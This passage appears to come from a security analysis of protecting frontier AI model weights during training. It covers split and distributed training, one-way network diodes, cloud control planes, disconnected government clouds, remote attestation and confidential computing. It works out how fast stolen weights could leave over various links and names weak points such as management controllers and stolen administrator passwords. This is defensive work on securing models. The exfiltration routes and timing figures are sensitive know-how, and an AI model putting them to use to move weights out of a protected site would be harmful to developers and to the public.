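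However, the remote site can't keep producing useful rollouts from old weights. Sending it the illustrative model's new weights would take 4.4 gigabits per second if done hourly, or 185 megabits per second if done daily (calculated). Less frequent updates reduce the traffic but make the rollouts more stale. Like a serving site, the remote site holds the full weights, so it needs as much protection as the training site.

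A developer could reduce the outward flow by carrying the main weights to the remote site once, on a drive, and then training only a small add-on. Sending out a 1-billion-parameter add-on once a day would average 185 kilobits per second, and at that rate the compact copy would take at least 100 days to send out. The rate is still about seven times RAND's example limit, and training only an add-on restricts how much the model can change. This is probably the best of these compromises for a company willing to guard both sites.

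### Splitting the model between sites

A site doesn't have to hold a complete model. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters by dividing its layers into seven stages. Each volunteer's machine held only one stage, and 330 machines took part over 40 days. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized one, and its training loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference.

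In this design, someone who broke into one machine would get about a seventh of the weights, less than the 25 percent that RAND warned might be dangerous. The pieces have to work together constantly, unlike the shares of a split backup. Each stage sends activations to the next and receives gradients back, so the traffic between them runs both ways. Machines that hold the same stage also exchange part of their weights to keep their copies similar.

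The volume is still large. Training on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days requires processing about 20 million tokens per 10-second step. If a stage passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers for each token, it sends 512 gigabits per second. Avraham and colleagues compress this traffic about a hundredfold, which would reduce it to roughly 5 gigabits per second. At that speed, a thief could receive the neighboring site's share, one seventh of the illustrative model, in about seven minutes (all calculated).

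Splitting the model across sites makes it harder to steal by carrying a disk out of a single building. It protects much less against an intruder who can move between sites over the network.

### One facility per enclave

Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to one facility and ban direct network links between enclaves, which rules out nearly all of these methods for models that need SL5 protection. They acknowledge that under these rules, training across distant sites may be impossible or have to work very differently from current practice.

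In one speculative example, sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients once a day on physical media. With the same storage drives and six-hour road trip assumed for backups, a 2 TB exchange would take less than seven hours, so a daily schedule is physically possible. It is much less certain that the training would work.

Ordinary training with 10-second steps runs 8,640 steps a day, far more than the 24 to 100 between exchanges in the tests above. Reinforcement learning may suit the schedule better because its updates can take longer. For example, a program that waits for long rollouts and updates the weights every 10 minutes makes only 144 updates a day. That is close to the range tested for ordinary training, though those results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

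Each site would continue training while the drives were on the road, so every update would arrive several hours late. Two sites would also need 180 deliveries over a 90-day run, compared with about 13 for weekly backups. Each delivery adds a risk of theft or a mistake with the keys.

Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance links as an open question, even for links with several approved encryption devices in series, and ask for evidence. One danger is that a spy agency could record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later if it finds a flaw or steals a key. At 3.2 gigabits per second, a 90-day run would send about 3.1 petabytes in each direction (our calculation), which a state could easily afford to store.

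Encryption also protects data only between the two encryption devices. An intruder who controls a machine at one site can use the link to attack the other, and the encryption will hide the attack from anyone watching the cable. The draft does not settle how to back up encryption devices that stop all traffic when they fail. With ordinary data-parallel training, such a failure would halt both sites within one step, while Decoupled DiLoCo would let at least one of them continue.

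### Putting all the sites inside one boundary

Google's approach runs counter to the SL5 draft. Douillard presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use spare computing wherever it is, over connections that data centers can get without building a new network. A company can't do this with an SL5 model, because it would have to shield, guard and staff each location first, which makes no sense for chips that are available only at night.

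Even without an outside link, a single-site enclave can use Google's independent groups to keep a hardware failure from stopping the whole run. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, dividing them into eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 58 to 88 percent.

If one building is too small, the next option is several buildings on one guarded campus. Thiergart and colleagues require a protected cable route for all enclave traffic that leaves its hardened area, including encrypted traffic between buildings. They intend these routes for nearby connections. They haven't decided whether enclaves must be separated by rack, room or building, and they don't say whether a campus counts as one facility. If it does, a company could run ordinary data-parallel training across the buildings at full speed, without DiLoCo.

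The company would have to treat distant sites and the fiber between them as one enclave. The enclave's boundary could still be inbound-only, because the gradients would never cross it. But guarding hundreds of kilometers of fiber is impractical, so the design would depend on the encryption that Thiergart and colleagues doubt.

In data-parallel training, each site holds a full copy of the model, so adding sites also adds places to steal it from. If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft across eight sites is 7.7 percent. Each site also needs its own guards, spare parts and repair staff.

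A company with two distant data centers can avoid the problem by giving them different jobs. One could train the protected model while the other runs experiments on lower-risk models and sends code and data to the first through a diode. The company would have fewer chips for its largest training run, but the gradients would never have to leave the first site.

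## Can a cloud customer have a one-way boundary?

A cloud customer can have a one-way boundary only if it rents close to a whole building and the provider's links to that building are removed. A company that owns its data centers decides which cables enter them, but a tenant uses machines that a cloud company installs, connects and manages. In an ordinary cloud region, the provider's control plane exchanges messages with every rented machine, even if the tenant sends nothing out.

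### Renting a cluster, step by step

Suppose a developer rents 12,500 servers in an ordinary region to train the illustrative model.

1. An engineer sends the control plane a signed request for the machines.
2. The control plane checks who signed it and whether that person may create machines.
3. A scheduler picks servers with free accelerators and orders the host software on each one to start a virtual machine. Host software is the provider's program that runs beneath the tenant's and can divide one server among several tenants.
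4. The host software attaches disks, which are often in separate storage servers, and reports success or failure.
5. During the run, the host software sends health reports, and the scheduler replaces servers that stop responding.
6. A metering program counts the hours and sends them to the billing system.
7. From time to time, the provider updates the host software and firmware, restarts servers or sends a technician.

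The table marks what crosses between the rented machines and the provider in each exchange.

| Exchange | Into the rented machines | Out of them | How it could work behind an inward diode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating machines | Commands | Success or failure | Run the control plane inside |
| Identity checks | Approval or refusal | Requests to check a user | Run the login service inside |
| Host software | Updates and settings | Version numbers, errors | Bring updates in and install them locally |
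| Storage | Data the program reads | Data it writes, including checkpoints | Put the storage inside |
| Scheduling | Work assignments | Free capacity | Run the scheduler inside |
| Health reports | Requests for readings | Readings | Keep the monitoring inside |
| Billing | Nothing | Hours used | Charge a fixed fee |
| Maintenance | Restart commands, technicians | Test results, failed parts | Use staff on site |

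Relocation works for almost every row, but it requires moving the provider's control plane into the enclave, along with the name, time and license servers that an enclave needs anyway. In an ordinary region, the provider can't move the control plane into one tenant's enclave because it also serves thousands of other customers.

The exchanges also differ enormously in size. If each server sends a 100-byte billing record every hour, the cluster sends a total of 2.8 kilobits per second. A copy of the weights would take about 180 years to leave at that rate. Saving a 14 TB checkpoint every 48 minutes, by contrast, takes an average of 39 gigabits per second, and a link that fast could carry the weights to the storage servers in about seven minutes (all figures are calculated).

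### Why a firewall rule is not a diode

A tenant can set the cloud's firewall to block all outbound traffic. This stops careless employees and most ordinary malware from sending data out, but the rule is only a setting in the provider's control plane. Anyone who steals the right administrator's password, at the tenant or at the provider, can remove it.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes how the administrators of a control plane can shut down a rented machine, duplicate it or change its settings, including its security rules. Duplication is the most worrying of these for a developer, because a copy of the machine's disk may contain a checkpoint.

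The firewall rule also covers only the tenant's network. Each server has a second connection, from its management controller to the provider's management network. Guo and Tomlinson explain that these controllers can install firmware and change how the server starts up without involving its operating system. A tenant normally can't see the cables for this second connection, let alone put a diode on them.

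A cloud customer doesn't get a one-way boundary just by owning a diode. In one of the sample designs AWS has published for moving data between two security zones in its cloud, the customer keeps the transfer equipment at its own location. The customer then controls that path between the zones, but the provider still controls every other cable leading out of its buildings.

### Four ways to rent

Renting bare machines removes the provider's host software, so the tenant controls everything from the operating system up, but the management controller and its network remain. Earlier tenants are also a risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that someone with full access to such a server can plant lasting malware in its startup firmware.

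The other two arrangements cut the connection to the provider's public cloud. In a dedicated building, a local control plane manages only one customer's machines. A disconnected government region is a complete cloud, run by the provider on isolated networks for many government users.

| Arrangement | Who runs the control plane | Provider's link to the machines | Inbound-only boundary for the tenant |
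|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary region | Provider | Constant and two-way | No |
| Rented bare machines | Provider | Two-way management network | No |
| Dedicated building with its own control plane | Tenant or a partner | None needed | Yes, if the tenant controls the cables |
| Disconnected government region | Provider's vetted staff | Two-way, but within the region | No, because the provider holds the region's boundary |

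### How disconnected clouds operate

Microsoft sells disconnected operations for Azure Local, and Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. Both provide a local control plane for machines on the customer's premises. AWS runs Secret and Top Secret regions for the US government and says the Top Secret regions have "complete physical and network isolation".

**Updates** come in as files. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* tells customers to download a ready-made virtual machine of more than 250 GB, which contains the control plane, and put it on a file share or portable media. Later updates come in Microsoft's monthly packages. Google has customers download its software on a connected computer, carry it in on a portable drive and check the software's hash. A diode could replace the drive in either case, and at 10 gigabits per second, 250 GB would cross in a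 little over three minutes.

AWS built its own transfer service, AWS Diode, to control data flowing into its classified regions. Users place files in ordinary AWS storage and the service moves them across. According to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), companies could use Diode only to support the US government, by supplying it with data or services. AWS presents it as an advantage that customers don't have to maintain the equipment, but this is a drawback for a tenant that wants to control its own boundary.

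**Outbound data** shrinks but doesn't always disappear. A normal Azure Local system sends Microsoft resource names, usage and billing data, and must connect at least every 30 days, according to the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft says that in disconnected mode the system sends only registration data, at installation and license renewal. Microsoft needs no usage reports because it charges by the number of processor cores the customer plans to manage, on an annual term. But it also tells customers who choose the air-gapped option that they will have to bring updates in and send support logs out. A developer could withhold the logs and have its own staff diagnose faults.

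Google states that its air-gapped product never needs a connection to Google Cloud, and promises in its datasheet that the racks can remain disconnected "in perpetuity". The product can also keep backups in a remote data center, but the operator of a training cluster would have to leave that option off because it would create a bulk outbound flow.

The AWS Top Secret cloud spans several distant regions and offers high-bandwidth connections to customers' own networks. It is isolated from the public internet, but its users can send data in and take results out. A spy who reached the weights there would have to get them out through another classified network. That is a considerable obstacle, but unlike a diode, it doesn't make the connection one-way.

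Who operates the cloud depends on the product. AWS supports its Top Secret cloud around the clock with US citizens who hold security clearances. The customer or a partner can operate Google's system, and Google divides the work among people responsible for the infrastructure, the platform and the applications. Google still surveys the site's space, power, cooling and connectivity before a hardware supplier ships the racks.

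Isolation leaves a cloud customer with fewer services and can require extra hardware. While its product was in preview, Microsoft listed 12 supported services, including virtual machines, containers and key storage, but none designed for training models. The product's control plane needs a management cluster of at least three servers, with 96 GB of memory recommended for each. Directions on Microsoft calls this extra hardware a significant drawback. Google warns that its usual programming interface for support requests may not be available.

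Services also reach the isolated AWS regions late. The Secret Region got a file-transfer service in May 2025 and, in August, a managed firewall that commercial regions already had, according to two AWS announcements (2025). Its software marketplace opened with 170 products from 30 companies, AWS reported.

A frontier developer could do without most of these services, since it mainly needs accelerators, storage and a fast network, and brings its own training software. Scale is a bigger concern, because a control plane meant for a few racks may not be able to manage 12,500 servers. Microsoft names oil rigs and factories as typical sites for its disconnected product.

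### Finished models run there, but training is only a plan

Classified networks already host finished frontier models. In May 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret data and for a semi-official level above that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that about 90 percent of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models by September. The move, which followed a contract dispute, shows that developers can get new models onto classified networks within months.

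Training on classified data was still at the planning stage in March 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing a report that month in MIT Technology Review, describes plans to train military versions of commercial models. Until then, models on classified networks could read secret data but not learn from it. A copy of an existing model would be trained on classified data in an accredited data center, after a trial on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

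There appears to be no public report that this training has begun. Even if it has, adapting an existing model is a much smaller job than training a frontier model from scratch, which no one is publicly known to have done in a disconnected cloud. It may still be possible, because most of the flows that training needs can move inside a boundary, but a developer who tried it would be the first to find out what goes wrong.

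Government users also report that restrictions slow their work. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that offered no programming interface and no way to build agents, so isolation can't be the only cause of the gap.

### Checking a machine in someone else's building

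A tenant who can't inspect a rented server can ask its hardware for evidence. In remote attestation, a chip signs a record of the software it has started, using a secret key that never leaves the hardware. As the server starts up, the chip computes a hash of each program before it runs and combines it with the hashes so far:

R_new = H(R_old, H(program))

H is the hash function and R is the running record, which begins at a fixed value. The final R depends on every program and on their order, so a change to any of them produces a different result. The usual check then takes four steps:

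1. The verifier, a computer the tenant trusts, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs that number together with R and returns the result.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the random number, and whether R matches the approved software.
4. If everything matches, the verifier releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents replays, as it does for a stop command sent over a two-way link, but it also requires the check to send data both ways. If the verifier is outside an inward diode, it can send its challenge but can't receive the response.

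Putting the verifier inside the boundary restores all four steps. The list of approved software can come in through the diode, and accelerators that fail the check never receive the key. But the tenant's headquarters can't see any of this, so it has to trust whoever controls the verifier. If the provider's staff could reprogram the verifier, they could make it approve anything, so it should be in a locked cabinet that only the tenant can open.

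With only an outward diode, the chips can send signed reports on a schedule. An outside verifier can still confirm which chip signed each report and what software that chip had started. A counter and a timestamp in each report help the verifier reject replayed reports. But it can't request a new report when something looks suspicious, or send back a key.

An operator can check that reports are fresh by broadcasting a new random number inward every minute and having the chips include the latest one in their reports. A report can't be older than the number it contains. Together, the two links form a two-way connection, but it needs little outward capacity. If each of 100,000 accelerators sends a 1 kB report once a day, the average is 9.3 kilobits per second, about 37 percent of RAND's example limit (calculated). A verifier inside could instead check every chip and send out one signed summary.

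Attestation can't confirm to a tenant that a promised diode is in place. A signed report identifies the software on a chip, but the chip can't detect where the cable outside the server leads or whether data can travel back along it, so someone has to inspect the link in person.

### What the provider can still do

Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware that prevents the cloud provider from accessing a running program's memory. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operating system and the host software can't read. The hardware also disables debugging tools there. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer versions of this, and NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has it built in, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

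| Action by the provider or an intruder there | With confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Reading the weights in memory | Blocked, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Copying the tenant's disks | Yields only encrypted data, if the tenant holds the key |
| Starting altered software | Attestation reveals it, and the verifier withholds the key |
| Tapping the links between accelerators | Depends on whether the hardware encrypts them |
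| Seeing how much data leaves, and when | Still possible |
| Changing the firewall rules | Still possible |
| Switching the machines off | Still possible |

During training, a cluster's accelerators constantly exchange gradients as large as the weights, so the links between them are critical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links out of their paper, which covers only running finished models. Their design principles are therefore weak evidence that a tenant could train a frontier model without trusting the provider.

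The tenant also has to trust that nobody has stolen the signing key from the hardware, because a thief could use it to forge reports. Limits on the provider's staff are hard for an outsider to confirm. AWS designed Nitro, the system that runs its rented machines, to give AWS operators no access, and a third party has reviewed that claim.

Confidential computing doesn't limit how much data leaves. If malware gets into the approved software, it can read the weights inside the protected area and send them out over any open link, and encryption hides the theft from the provider. A diode would stop that but wouldn't prevent a provider's technician from reading memory on site. A customer who worries about both its own software and its provider needs both confidential computing and a diode.

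### What a real boundary would take

To get a true inbound-only boundary, a tenant needs control of the building's cables and of the software that manages the machines. Its contract with the provider would have to include terms like these:

- The tenant gets a separate building or sealed hall with no other customers in it. Inspectors it chooses trace every cable before the machines start work, including the management network and any backup modem.
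- The tenant owns the diode and controls the room that contains it.
- The control plane, storage, login service and encryption keys stay inside, and the provider has no account on any of them.
- The provider charges for installed accelerators rather than metered use.
- The provider sends updates in through the diode, and the tenant decides when to install them.
- Technicians follow the tenant's access rules, and any part that may hold weights stays behind for destruction, even when the lease ends.

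The tenant would lose most of the flexibility that makes clouds attractive, because it could use only the servers already in its sealed hall. AWS advertises that customers can start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes, which is possible because other customers aren't using those servers at that moment.

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 accelerators for a 90-day training run and 40,000 for the rest of the year, at $2 per accelerator-hour. Renting only what it needs would cost $960 million a year, while renting all 100,000 year-round would cost $1.75 billion. The real difference is probably smaller, because clusters this large often come with long contracts anyway and the developer could use spare accelerators for experiments inside the boundary.

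The tenant would also need its own spare servers, control-plane engineers and specialists on every shift, which the provider normally shares among many customers. The 13 extra specialists from the earlier staffing estimate would cost $5.2 million a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of the idle accelerators in this example. A large developer's extra spending would therefore go mainly to unused capacity.

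These terms are easiest to agree on before construction. A provider can leave its own management network out of a new hall, but in an occupied hall it would first have to move other customers' machines and replace the shared control plane.
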